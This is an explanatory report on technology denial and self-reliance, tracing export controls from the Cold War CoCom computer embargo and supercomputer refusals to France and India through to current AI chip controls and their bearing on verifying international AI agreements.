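# Technology denial and rival self-reliance, from CoCom to AI chip controls

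## What is technology denial, and why does it matter for AI agreements?

Technology denial means refusing a country goods, tools or know-how to limit what it can build. The United States has practised it in peacetime since 1949, when Congress passed the Export Control Act and Western governments formed the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Until 1994, members of this informal body agreed on what they would not sell to communist countries. Since 2018 the main target has been China, and the most important goods are advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. According to the Takshashila Institution's *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare* (2026), China now uses its own economic tools to deny other countries capability as well as to force concessions.

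Technology denial matters for AI agreements because many proposed agreements rely on the same tools. They assume that governments can count a country's chips and cut off its supply if it cheats. Both are much easier when the country buys its chips abroad. A country is self-reliant in a technology when it can design, make and run it without inputs that a rival can cut off. If years of denial have already pushed a country into self-reliance, an agreement that depends on these tools may come too late to work there.

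### What the denying country is after

In 1958, the economist Thomas Schelling defined export controls as a way to weaken another country's military by enough to justify the harm to the country imposing them, including any loss to its own military strength. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) still finds this definition useful. *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (Kilcrease, 2026), a study of twenty cases of American economic pressure, distinguishes technology denial from coercion. Coercive sanctions try to change what a government does, while denial limits what it could do in a later crisis, whether or not it changes its mind.

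Governments also use the same lists and licences for purposes other than pure denial, often several at once. In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, Goswami (2026) sensibly points out that one can judge a denial regime only against its makers' purpose.

The most modest purpose of technology denial is delay. Reinsch (2020), a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thinks that a policy of letting adversaries acquire nothing they need is bound to fail. But he thinks a government can make a technology take ten years to acquire instead of five, at ten times the planned cost, and use the extra time to speed up its own progress. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that slowing China is also the stated intent of the chip controls. A policy meant to delay a rival can succeed even if the rival eventually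 acquires the technology.

Punishment is an older purpose of export controls. The New Paradigms Forum's *Export Controls and National Security Strategy in the 21st Century* classes the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 as punishment, along with President Carter's embargo on farm exports to the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan. Kilcrease describes some of the American restrictions on Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment, as penalties for breaking sanctions, mixed in with measures to protect American networks.

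Governments also use export controls to bargain. Washington used them to press Iran and North Korea for nuclear concessions, as *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls* (2023), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, notes. In May 2025 the Commerce Department told makers of chip-design software that they needed a licence to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* warns that trading controls away like this puts their long-term credibility at risk.

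The last purpose is to enforce an agreement by cutting off supplies to a country that breaks it. Nuclear trade offers a partial precedent. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water supplied by the United States, both for peaceful purposes. The main supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their terms of sale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them, along with sanctions and visa bans.

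These purposes can conflict, even though they share the same paperwork. Delay can succeed even if the rival eventually becomes self-reliant. Bargaining works only while the rival still wants the goods and believes it will get them if it gives way. Enforcement is the most demanding, because the rival has to stay dependent for as long as the agreement lasts and believe that good behaviour will keep the supplies coming. A government that refuses to sell chips for ten years to gain time will have less leverage afterwards, because the rival will depend less on its chips.

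### How an export control works

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before anyone may sell or transfer a listed item abroad. American controls matter most for chips, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, the guide at the front of its Export Administration Regulations, requires an exporter to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

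Whether an export needs a licence usually depends on the item and its destination. The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a code and one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter looks up those reasons for the destination country in a chart. An X in the cell means that the sale needs a licence, unless an exception in the regulations applies.

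Even when the cell is blank, the buyer or the use can trigger a licence requirement. The best-known buyer restriction is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations, including Huawei, that may receive US-controlled items only under licence. So a seller may be able to ship an ordinary component to one Chinese company without a licence but need one, which the government can refuse, to ship it to another.

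The controls also apply abroad. A trader in Singapore who ships an American-made chip to a third country is re-exporting it, and may need the same kind of licence as a seller in California. A machine built in Germany can fall under American rules if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of it. The foreign direct product rule also covers goods made abroad with American technology or tools, even if the goods contain nothing American. Since nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, this rule lets Washington control chips that never enter the United States.

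That is a very long reach on paper, but the goods are hard to follow in practice. Galeev and Sastry point out in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that only the United States, among CoCom's 17 members, controlled re-exports, and that CoCom often failed because nobody could track equipment once it had left the factory. A licence records what a buyer promised, and the supplier learns more only if someone goes to check on the equipment.

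### What an AI chip needs

AI chips are processors built to do huge amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. Modern AI systems need thousands of them, both to train a model and to run it. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, begins its explanation with design. Companies such as Nvidia, Google, AMD and Huawei design the chips using specialised software of the kind at issue in the 2025 bargain over magnets.

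Most companies that design AI chips do not manufacture them. They send their designs to a factory, which for nearly all leading AI chips belongs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The chips a factory can make depend on its process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. The industry names nodes in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The number is now more a label than a measurement, but a smaller number still means that more transistors fit into the same area.

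Getting to a smaller node is largely a problem of printing, or lithography. A machine shines light through a pattern, shrinks the image with lenses or mirrors, and projects it onto a disc of light-sensitive silicon. It then moves the disc and prints again, until it has covered the whole disc with one layer. A finished chip takes 100 or more layers. As ASML's *Light and lasers* explains, shorter wavelengths print smaller features. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, which they make by hitting droplets of molten tin with laser pulses 50,000 times a second.

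Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and China cannot buy them. A factory without EUV can still print fine features by splitting one layer into several DUV exposures. According to IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, this requires more steps and accumulates more alignment error. The lack of EUV therefore slows a chipmaker and raises its costs but does not stop it outright.

The logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, is useless if data reaches it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory dies. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it. Packaging then puts the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin slice of silicon, which connects them through thousands of tiny wires. Any of these steps can hold up production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* documents that packaging was the main bottleneck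 in late 2024 and early 2025. By the end of 2025, memory was probably the tightest constraint.

Finished chips still need networks to connect them, because processors sit idle while they wait for data from one another. They also need software. Nvidia's platform for programming its chips is CUDA, and Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips is CANN, which Epoch AI judges to be far less mature. AI models run on top of this hardware and software.

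The AI technology stack runs from manufacturing tools up through chips, memory, networks and software to models. A country can be self-reliant in some of these layers but not others. It may design excellent chips, for example, and still depend on foreign suppliers for memory. A supplier that controls a layer the country cannot replace keeps some leverage over everything above it.

### What an agreement might limit

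An AI agreement could in principle restrict what models can do, which methods or data developers use, or how many chips a country owns. In spring 2026, international proposals were still conceptual or in early negotiation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). A strict agreement might look like the draft treaty on superintelligence, which would cap the computing power used to train a model. It would also have governments locate existing AI chips and gather them into known sites, track new ones as they leave the factory, and monitor what the chips do.

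Computing power, or compute, is the usual thing to count because the alternatives are hard to track. Anyone can copy a trained model as a file, and a new training method may fit into a few pages. Ansari argues that compute has three advantages. Inspectors can detect it, because large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity. Governments can deny people access to it by restricting chips. It also has a natural unit, the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a single addition or multiplication.

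The European Union's AI Act already works this way, presuming that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that lower rate, 10,000 of them would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach the threshold in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. At around 1,000 watts per chip, they would draw about 10 megawatts throughout, which would be hard to supply outside a large facility.

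The H100 also serves as a unit for comparing chips. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. Epoch AI estimates that the 5.9 million chips Nvidia will sell in 2026 come to about 23 million H100-equivalents.

Compute thresholds have weaknesses even where every chip is visible. Compute is a proxy for what a model can do, and developers can improve a model after training, or train a small one to imitate a large one, without crossing the threshold. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because the compute used to train leading models has been doubling about every six months. And the European, American and British schemes that Ansari reviews all relied on developers to report their own figures.

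The more important weakness for this report is industrial. Governments can restrict chips, and can hope to track new ones, because so few factories make them. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could produce chips below 14 nanometres. Ansari expects production to become less concentrated, possibly over the same period that engineers need to develop better ways of checking.

### The argument as a chain

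Put together, the worry about denial and AI agreements runs as follows:

1. Denial makes the rival build its own version of the technology.
2. The home-built version becomes good enough.
3. The supplier loses sight of what the rival is doing, and influence over it.
4. The separate technology spreads to other countries.
5. Inspectors can no longer reach it.

Each link can fail separately, and the sections that follow test them in turn. The arithmetic of chains is unkind to long arguments. If each of five independent links had an 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time. (These links are not fully independent, and inspectors could lose their reach inside the rival country without the technology spreading anywhere, so this is a caution and not an estimate.)

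*How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026) warns that restricting a technology can spur the advances the restriction was meant to prevent. But a country may want self-reliance anyway, in which case denial affects at most how fast it builds its own. China announced in 2014, four years before Washington began to tighten its controls, that it meant to have a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. A country may also smuggle what it cannot buy, as the Soviet Union often did, and build less of its own.

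Whether home-made technology is "good enough" depends on what it is used for. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison of CoCom with the present controls, argues that a country can compete militarily with technology well short of the frontier; the Soviet Union trailed for decades and remained dangerous throughout. For an AI agreement, home-made chips are good enough if the country can produce enough of them to train or run a system that the agreement forbids. A large supply of weak chips might meet that standard even if a small batch of better ones would not.

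Some theory supports the idea that suppliers lose visibility and influence. Goswami draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a state can use its central place in a trading network to coerce others, but that doing so eventually drives them to build their own networks, which erodes the state's advantage. Suppliers may well lose influence this way. It is less clear that they lose visibility, because CoCom's members often had little idea to begin with where their computers ended up.

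Goswami likens a denial regime to a private club, which becomes unstable once outsiders can start a rival club. An excluded country can do this only if it has a product that others want. Galeev and Sastry found that Soviet computers rarely crossed borders, even within the Eastern Bloc, whereas China has an export market.

The step to inspection may be the least secure of the five, though it looks the most natural. The draft treaty on superintelligence does rely on the concentrated supply chain to track new chips, and a country with its own factories would be outside that chain. But a government that signs an agreement can open its factories to inspectors, no matter who built the machines inside, and Ansari rates physical inspection as something states could do today. Self-reliance removes the supplier's records and its power to insist on inspection. Inspection then depends on consent, which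 a government that has been denied technology for years might not give. CISSM remarked in 2023 that hardly anyone had studied how denying technology to China and Russia affects the prospects of cooperating with them.

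## Did CoCom make the Soviet computer industry independent?

The Soviet computer industry became only partly independent under CoCom. By the late 1970s the Soviet Union and its allies were making thousands of computers and buying relatively few from the West. But they had taken the design of their main computers, and much of the software, from IBM, and some of their factory machinery came from the United States, Western Europe and Japan. It is hard to say how much of this was due to CoCom, because Moscow had its own reasons for building computers at home, and their poor quality had domestic causes too.

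### A gentlemen's agreement

CoCom ran an embargo for more than forty years without a treaty. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted that the members had ever written their agreement down. No member had a legal duty to follow the group's decisions, which had to be unanimous. Mid-level diplomats and technical specialists met in Paris and kept nearly everything they did secret. At first, American aid held the group together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion in aid, while the region's trade with Eastern Europe totaled about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

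CoCom's members kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods that might have military uses. Most disputes were over the industrial list, which included computers. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive goods on it without the group's permission. They could sell some of the others up to a quota, and the rest as long as they monitored how the buyer used them. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by the summer of 1958. In 1976 it had 149.

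A firm could ask, through its government, for a one-off exception to sell an embargoed item, and CoCom rarely refused. In 1974 it refused 12 of 1,380 requests. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. But the refusals alone understate the embargo's effect. In 1976 applicants withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that CoCom approved. The figures also leave out any sales that firms never proposed.

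The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused in 1977, yet about half of all requests for exceptions came from American exporters. The Office of Technology Assessment thought computers might explain the large American share of requests, since American firms were often the preferred or only supplier. Computers made up between half and two-thirds of the value of approved exceptions every year from 1973 to 1977.

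If CoCom did not approve an export, the government proposing it could still go ahead by declaring a national interest, but members did this only about a dozen times in thirty years. More often they kept awkward cases out of CoCom and settled them directly between governments, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China.

### How the limits on computers moved

A strict embargo on computers lasted until 1971, according to *Safeguarding Détente* (Daniels, 2022), a history of American sales of large computers to the Soviet Union. In 1970 the US government refused to let Control Data Corporation sell its 6600 to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov. The 6600 was up to 46 times faster than the best Soviet machine. The US government then vetoed the sale of a slower British computer, the ICL 1906-A, to the same institute. Edward Heath, the British prime minister, raised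 the veto with President Nixon, who agreed to reopen the case.

From 1971, Western firms could sell the Soviets large computers if the buyer promised to use them for civilian work and let the seller and the US government check on site. American critics worried that the Soviets would divert computing time to military work in bursts as short as a tenth of a second. Still, accepting inspection was a major concession for Moscow, which did not allow foreign nuclear inspectors on its soil until 1986. It accepted computer inspectors fifteen years earlier because it wanted the computers. For anyone who hopes to verify an AI agreement through a country's dependence on foreign chips, this is the most encouraging episode in CoCom's history. But inspection was a condition of sale, so it did not cover computers that the Soviets designed and built themselves.

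In 1974 the Nixon administration loosened the rules for more ordinary computers. The text of the decision is in a CIA file, *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976). The administration rated computers by processing data rate, roughly the number of bits a machine could handle each second, and raised the ceiling for simplified approval from 8 million to 32 million. The seller had to visit the more powerful machines under the ceiling every month and report how they were being used. Anything above the ceiling needed a separate review.

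The same decision kept the restrictions on the technology and factories for making computers, so the Soviet Union could buy more American machines but not much help in building its own. This made sense for a supplier that wanted to keep its customer dependent. A Pentagon panel under J. Fred Bucy argued similarly in 1976, urging the government to control know-how more than products.

CoCom's controls loosened gradually until 1979. A CIA paper on the organisation gives three reasons: members wanted the trade, countries outside CoCom had begun to sell the same goods, and the Soviets could make more of them at home. The third reason reverses the usual worry that denial encourages self-reliance. Soviet self-reliance weakened the embargo, because there was less point in withholding goods the Soviets already made.

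The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the election of Ronald Reagan brought tighter controls. *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* (Mann, 1985) describes the computer agreement that came into force in January 1985. A member could sell machines rated at 5 to 15 million bits per second at its own discretion, as long as it reported the sales each month. Machines of 28 to 48 million went through a 30-day review that favoured approval. Above 48 million, any member could veto the sale. This agreement and the one eleven years earlier used their thresholds slightly differently, but the ceiling had risen by only about half. Western computers improved much faster than that, so the higher limit was more restrictive in practice.

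CoCom relaxed its limits as the Eastern bloc broke up. In 1990, according to Tech Monitor, firms could apply to export systems of up to 1,000 million bits per second. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, which had agreed to prevent re-export, might be allowed twice that. In 1991 CoCom halved its core list of civilian technologies, which it had already cut by a third in 1990. Tech Monitor reported that Western firms would finally be able to sell the Soviets minicomputers, personal computers and workstations. The Soviet Union collapsed a few months later, which removed the main reason for the embargo, and CoCom closed in 1994. Members of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, report sensitive sales to each other but cannot veto one another's decisions.

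### From MESM to Ryad

The Soviet Union was among the first countries to build electronic computers. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) begins with the MESM, which Soviet engineers started in 1948 and had running in 1951. It was the first electronic computer in continental Europe to keep its program in memory, and it came two years after the first British one and a year after the first American ones. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into serial production. Its engineers knew Western work mostly from technical journals.

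Early computers in both countries did scientific and engineering calculations. The Americans pulled away in the 1950s, when firms that already sold cash registers and punched-card machines to offices found that businesses would pay for computers to handle payrolls and records, a much bigger use. The Soviet Union had no such office-machine industry. It also leaned towards analog machines, which represent numbers as voltages and suited the equations its engineers wanted to solve. By 1961 it had designed almost two dozen digital models, but it had built only a few hundred computers across all the models that went into production.

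American computer production soon far exceeded Soviet production. The M-20, which the Soviet military used, had no transistorised version until late 1964. The two versions together sold perhaps 3,000 units over about 15 years. IBM built more than 14,000 of its transistorised 1400 series between 1960 and 1963 alone.

The BESM-6, a scientific computer, was the best Soviet design of the 1960s. Until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as any other in serial production in the country. Goodman rates it as fast as Control Data's 3600 but much slower than the 6600, which had come out a year or two earlier. Its memory, tape drives and printers were slow. Soviet factories built just over 150 in twelve years.

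Soviet planners needed a family of compatible computers to run the economy, so that a railway yard that outgrew a small machine could move its programs to a larger one without rewriting them. The first Soviet attempt was the Ural-10 series, three models that went into production in 1965. They were hard to program and badly suited to keeping records, and Soviet factories probably made fewer than 1,000 of them. IBM introduced its own compatible family, the System/360, at almost the same time and had built more than 35,000 of them by 1970.

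In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to build a family of computers based on IBM's System/360 design, called the Unified System, or Ryad. It recruited Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland, several of which already had licences to make other Western designs and joined reluctantly. Some Soviet specialists thought it degrading to copy IBM. But the System/360 had already succeeded, and IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of years of work on software that Ryad users might be able to copy.

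Goodman calls the result a functional duplication. Ryad engineers designed their own circuits but gave their machines the same instructions and connections as IBM's, so that IBM's programs would run on them. The programs did not always run. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) describes an East German Ryad that ran IBM's operating system unaltered, and a failed Hungarian attempt to run an IBM program on a smaller model.

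Production went badly. The Soviet government never published a target, but the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) inferred from speeches, press reports and training plans that it was counting on making 3,000 to 5,000 Ryads a year by 1975. The agency expected a few hundred. It judged the programme at least three years late and short of almost everything it needed. Making 3,000 of the simplest models a year would have taken 50 to 60 million integrated circuits, but the country made only 30 to 40 million in 1972, and the armed forces wanted those too. The same plan called for 10,000 magnetic disk units, and Soviet factories made practically none.

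The new machines were also expensive. A mid-sized Ryad cost about 900,000 roubles, or $1.24 million at the official rate, roughly five times the price of the IBM model it resembled. It cost almost three times as much as the Minsk-32, an obsolete Soviet computer that broke down every 20 hours on average. Planners therefore kept the Minsk-32 in production and scheduled 900 for 1975.

Goodman reports that the Soviet bloc had several thousand Ryad computers, copies of IBM's System/360, in use by 1979, although output in the first half of the decade may have reached only a third of the plan. He thought the Soviet Union by then made more computer hardware than any country except the United States. This was a great advance by Soviet standards, and users could now count on having disks and printers that handled Cyrillic. But the bloc took as long to copy the System/360 as IBM had taken to create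 it.

### Buying, stealing and bidding

While it built Ryads, Moscow was also buying and stealing what it could. The first Western computer to reach the Soviet Union was a British Elliott 802 in 1959, and by 1973 the CIA counted about 200 imports from the West. Factory equipment mattered more than finished computers. The Soviets bought several dozen etching machines for circuit boards, mostly from American firms, and reportedly two complete circuit-board plants from France. They could not buy a whole plant for integrated circuits, and the CIA thought the embargo had hindered them there, but they still obtained a good deal of American, British, French and Japanese chip-making equipment.

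Most of the leaks were in Western Europe. Nearly 80% of the American enforcement cases reviewed in the CIA file from 1976 involved illegal activity there. Typically a firm shipped the goods from the United States under a valid licence and somebody diverted them after they arrived. Other CoCom governments investigated slowly and did not want American investigators working on their territory.

By the 1980s, Soviet intelligence employed several thousand officers to collect technology, according to a contemporary estimate cited in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023), a study for Stanford's Hoover History Lab. But the Soviet state was bad at distributing what it collected. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee would all pursue the same IBM computer, often outbidding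 one another. Ministries also asked several intelligence agencies for the same machine.

In the most notorious case, subsidiaries of Toshiba in Japan and Kongsberg in Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled machine tools in the early 1980s that CoCom plainly banned. The exporters barely hid the sales. According to Galeev and Sastry, the Norwegian paperwork described spare parts for a civilian plant, while the Japanese paperwork described older models that were not on the list. The suppliers kept updating the software in the Soviet Union until 1984. The machines helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines that were harder for American forces to track.

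The sale became public in 1987, and Congress was furious. In January 1988 CoCom's members agreed to enforce export controls more strictly but on fewer products. They hoped this would dissuade Congress from punishing the companies, according to a news report, *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* (1988). The United States imposed sanctions anyway. Galeev and Sastry found no other evasion that provoked a strong American response, although smugglers had also supplied semiconductor equipment and powerful computers that helped Soviet missile and aircraft designers.

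The Toshiba-Kongsberg case shows how much damage one breach can do, but it is less informative about the computer industry. A navy can use a few smuggled machines to make better propellers for years, while a country that wants computers in every factory needs thousands of them, with spare parts and people to repair them.

### What held the Soviets back

The CIA estimated in 1980 that the Soviet bloc's general-purpose computers had been about seven years behind the West's in the mid-1970s. It expected the lag to grow, leaving Soviet users in the late 1980s with machines like those the West had made in the early 1970s. The three main explanations for the lag are the embargo, the planned economy, and Moscow's decision to limit its ties to the Western computer industry.

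The case for the embargo is strongest in chip-making. The Ryad programme ran short of integrated circuits and disks, which CoCom's members made it hard for the Soviets to manufacture. In the early 1970s, for instance, Washington refused to let an American firm export two plants for magnetic tape and disk packs, worth nearly $50 million. The largest Ryads needed special fast circuits that Soviet factories could make only experimentally, and better tools would surely have helped.

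Galeev and Sastry go further and say that, for all practical purposes, CoCom worked. Most of their evidence is of leaks and weak enforcement, so their argument has to rest on the fact that the Soviets never caught up. Leese (2023), in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*, also credits the embargo with helping to keep the Soviets behind, though he concedes that embargoes had limited effects. He opens with a 1983 conversation in which Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, admitted that his country could not match American weapons for a generation or two because it lacked computers. But Ogarkov did not blame CoCom. He said that the Soviet Union needed an economic revolution, and wondered if it could have one without a political revolution.

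Levin and colleagues agree with Ogarkov. They report that even studies designed to measure how export controls affected Soviet technology found no substantial evidence of a large effect. Washington relaxed its controls from 1969 and tightened them again ten years later, and the gap persisted throughout. In their view, obtaining machines was easier than staffing a modern computer centre, because the Soviets lacked the engineers, analysts, managers and teachers it needed. They add that the Soviets had built a research system that was good at imitation but bad at invention.

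This is a useful corrective, but it does not prove that the embargo was harmless, because nobody can observe how the Soviet industry would have developed under free trade. Détente was a poor test, since Washington relaxed its controls mainly on finished computers but kept restricting the tools and know-how for making them. If those restrictions did the damage, the gap would have persisted anyway.

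There is much more direct evidence against the planned economy. Goodman explains that a computer factory's most important target was the number of processors it made. Printers and disk drives came second, and customers hardly counted, since the planners decided who they were. Managers risked missing the target if they tried a new design, and could expect a higher one the next year if they beat it. So factories delivered computers and left buyers to deal with the problems. A repair that took hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union. One agricultural institute in Uzbekistan kept its Ryad in a room without air conditioning, where it overheated. The institute's machines worked three hours a day instead of the planned fifteen.

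An export licence would not have fixed that or the management of Ryad, which the CIA thought was the programme's worst problem. Soviet sources said the project occupied 300,000 people across the bloc, when the entire American computer industry employed about 172,000.

But planning cannot be the whole explanation either, because the same system had produced the MESM. Goodman puts more weight on the Soviet Union's choice to keep what he calls a distant relationship, while other industrial countries let American firms into their markets and built their own industries on American technology or in competition with it. The Soviet Union restricted its specialists' travel and made poor use of the foreign technology it did obtain. Goodman also argues that the Soviet military could have had better transistorised computers before 1964 if it had insisted, and evidently decided they were not worth the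 money.

Goodman suspected that some of the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies were better at computing, for their size, than the Soviet Union, and thought their closer contact with the West was one of the main reasons. They also had planned economies and were subject to CoCom controls, although Washington licensed some IBM 360s to them early on. This rough comparison suggests that limited contact with the West held back Soviet computing, separately from the effects of central planning and CoCom.

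The choice was not entirely free, however. CoCom existed before the MESM ran its first program, so Moscow could never have had the relationship with IBM that Paris or Tokyo had. In *Minding the Gap*, a thesis on the 1960s, Cappiello (2010) argues that changes in Western controls led to corresponding changes in Soviet policy. Goodman probably underestimates the controls, giving them almost no role.

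The embargo looks like a real but secondary cause of the Soviet lag in computing. The government's lack of interest accounts for much of the lag before the mid-1960s. Once it did want computers in large numbers, central planning spoiled most of what the country built, while the embargo made good chips and disks harder to produce. This assessment mainly concerns civilian computing. Much of the Soviet computer industry worked on classified military machines, and Goodman warned that outsiders knew little about how good those were or how well the armed forces used them.

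### Tied to IBM

Denial did not simply make the Soviets self-reliant in computer design. They had several designs of their own in the 1950s and early 1960s, but by the late 1970s they were developing a second generation of Ryads to match IBM's next family, the System/370, and were basing other computers on American designs from Burroughs, Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment. The CIA observed that the bloc had committed itself to staying compatible with IBM. The bloc's engineers could not start work on their version of a machine until IBM had brought it out, which is one reason to expect the gap to last.

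Leese blames Soviet dependence on the West's willingness to sell. He argues that the Soviets cut back their own computer development under détente because they thought they could buy what they needed, and then stole it when the West became less willing to sell. If so, trade did more than denial to keep them dependent. He may be partly right, but the timing counts against his account. Moscow chose the IBM design in the late 1960s, before the large sales began, and in the early 1970s Soviet officials insisted that they were committed to Ryad and did not want large numbers of Western computers. The failure of the Ural series explains the decision better, because it led planners to trust a design that had already worked elsewhere.

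The bloc's dependence on IBM also gave Washington little power. Thousands of IBM customers around the world had its manuals and software, and much of the design had been published. Goodman thought that any serious attempt to keep the software from the Soviets would have hurt the United States more. The CIA found that IBM's technical documents, both public and confidential, had helped the Ryad engineers more than the IBM machines they obtained.

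Machinery was easier to control than manuals, which are hard to recall once shared. A government could block the sale of a factory by refusing to license it. In 1973 the Soviets were trying to buy complete automated plants for making integrated circuits, disk drives, magnetic tape and printers. The CIA predicted that without more Western help, they would struggle to mass-produce Ryads before 1980.

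## What did France, India and China do when refused supercomputers?

France, India and China all worked on their own computers, with very different results. France never built the large scientific machine that the United States had refused to sell it. India built a modest supercomputer in about three years, using imported processors. China built the fastest computer in the world, but its engineers were already well into the work when the United States refused. The US government's main worry each time was nuclear weapons, because weapons designers use supercomputers to simulate explosions they would otherwise have to test.

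### France: one customer refused

In April 1964 the US government adopted a directive, NSAM 294, against helping France build an independent nuclear force. Late that year, Secretary of State Dean Rusk explained in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant* that under this policy the United States should deny France whatever would significantly help it acquire such a force, and take equal care not to deny it anything else. Two computer sales were then under review, and Rusk was unsure whether blocking them would slow the French enough to justify interfering with trade.

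The French Atomic Energy Commission was interested in Control Data's new 6000 series, which included the 6600 that Washington later kept from the Soviet institute at Serpukhov. Washington refused a licence in May 1965, according to Inria's slides on the history of French supercomputing, *Séminaire supercalculateurs* (2013). In 1966 President de Gaulle's government launched Plan Calcul, France's first national computing programme, and created the company CII to make its computers.

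The plan was also a response to the American company General Electric taking control of Bull, the leading French computer maker, in 1964. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, cites government papers on Bull from January of that year, well before the refusal.

The plan was also a poor match for what France had been refused. CII was mainly meant to make mid-sized computers for business. The plan included a very large machine, the P4, but Inria's slides describe it as very vague, and CII never delivered it. *Plan Calcul* concludes that the government had wanted an ordinary commercial industry but instead became CII's funder, entrepreneur and customer. In 1976 CII merged into a company part-owned by Honeywell, another American firm.

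Washington had refused a particular user, so other French customers kept buying American computers and had little need for a French substitute. By 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any country except the United States. Control Data had supplied 32 of them, including seven from the 6000 series.

The refusal also did not stop France from building a hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1968. Pierre Billaud, who worked on the bomb, and his co-author stress that the government gave thermonuclear research little support before 1966, which suggests that computers were not the main obstacle.

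French weapons designers still wanted American computers a decade later. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, told the French that he would look favorably on a request for Control Data's 7600. His advisers Lodal and Sonnenfeldt reported in 1975 that the French had ordered one, but that licensing officials were still following the 1964 policy (*Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*). IBM had complained because the government had always told it that such sales were forbidden.

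The 1976 *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* recommended allowing the sale. Kissinger wrote that, if refused, the French might try to combine several weaker American computers they already had. Having to do so could slow their weapons programme somewhat but would not stop it. He also hoped that approval would encourage France to support tighter rules on nuclear exports, though Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had doubted that a single computer gave Washington enough leverage for that.

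### India: a smaller Cray, and a home-made rival

The United States refused to sell India one supercomputer but agreed to release a smaller one, so the denial was less complete than the usual story suggests. *Supercomputing in India*, a presentation by C-DAC, the state computing centre that came out of the episode, says India planned in the mid-1980s to buy an American supercomputer for weather forecasting and the United States denied the sale. But in November 1987 a foreign ministry official told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (1987), that Washington had agreed to release the Cray X-MP/14 and was refusing only the larger X-MP/24. He said the two models had identical processors and the smaller one met India's needs. India installed an X-MP/14 for its weather forecasters.

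India built its own machine anyway. According to UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, the government launched the project in 1987 because getting the Cray was taking too long and because it firmly believed Indian engineers could do the job. The next year it set up C-DAC to build a machine with a theoretical peak above 1 gigaflop, or a billion operations a second. C-DAC delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991, after 300 person-years of work.

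C-DAC managed this by connecting many cheap processors and dividing each calculation among them, which avoided the hardest part of Cray's approach, building the few extremely fast processors in an X-MP. The processors C-DAC used were British transputers, designed to be linked together, so India had learned to design and program a parallel computer but not to make its chips.

It is hard to tell how good the PARAMs were from their peak speeds, because parallel machines approach their peak only when a problem divides neatly among the processors. Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* called a later PARAM, with a peak of 2 gigaflops, theoretically ten times as powerful as Cray's J-90. But a J-90 had at least four processors, each with a peak of about 0.2 gigaflops, so the comparison seems to count only one of them.

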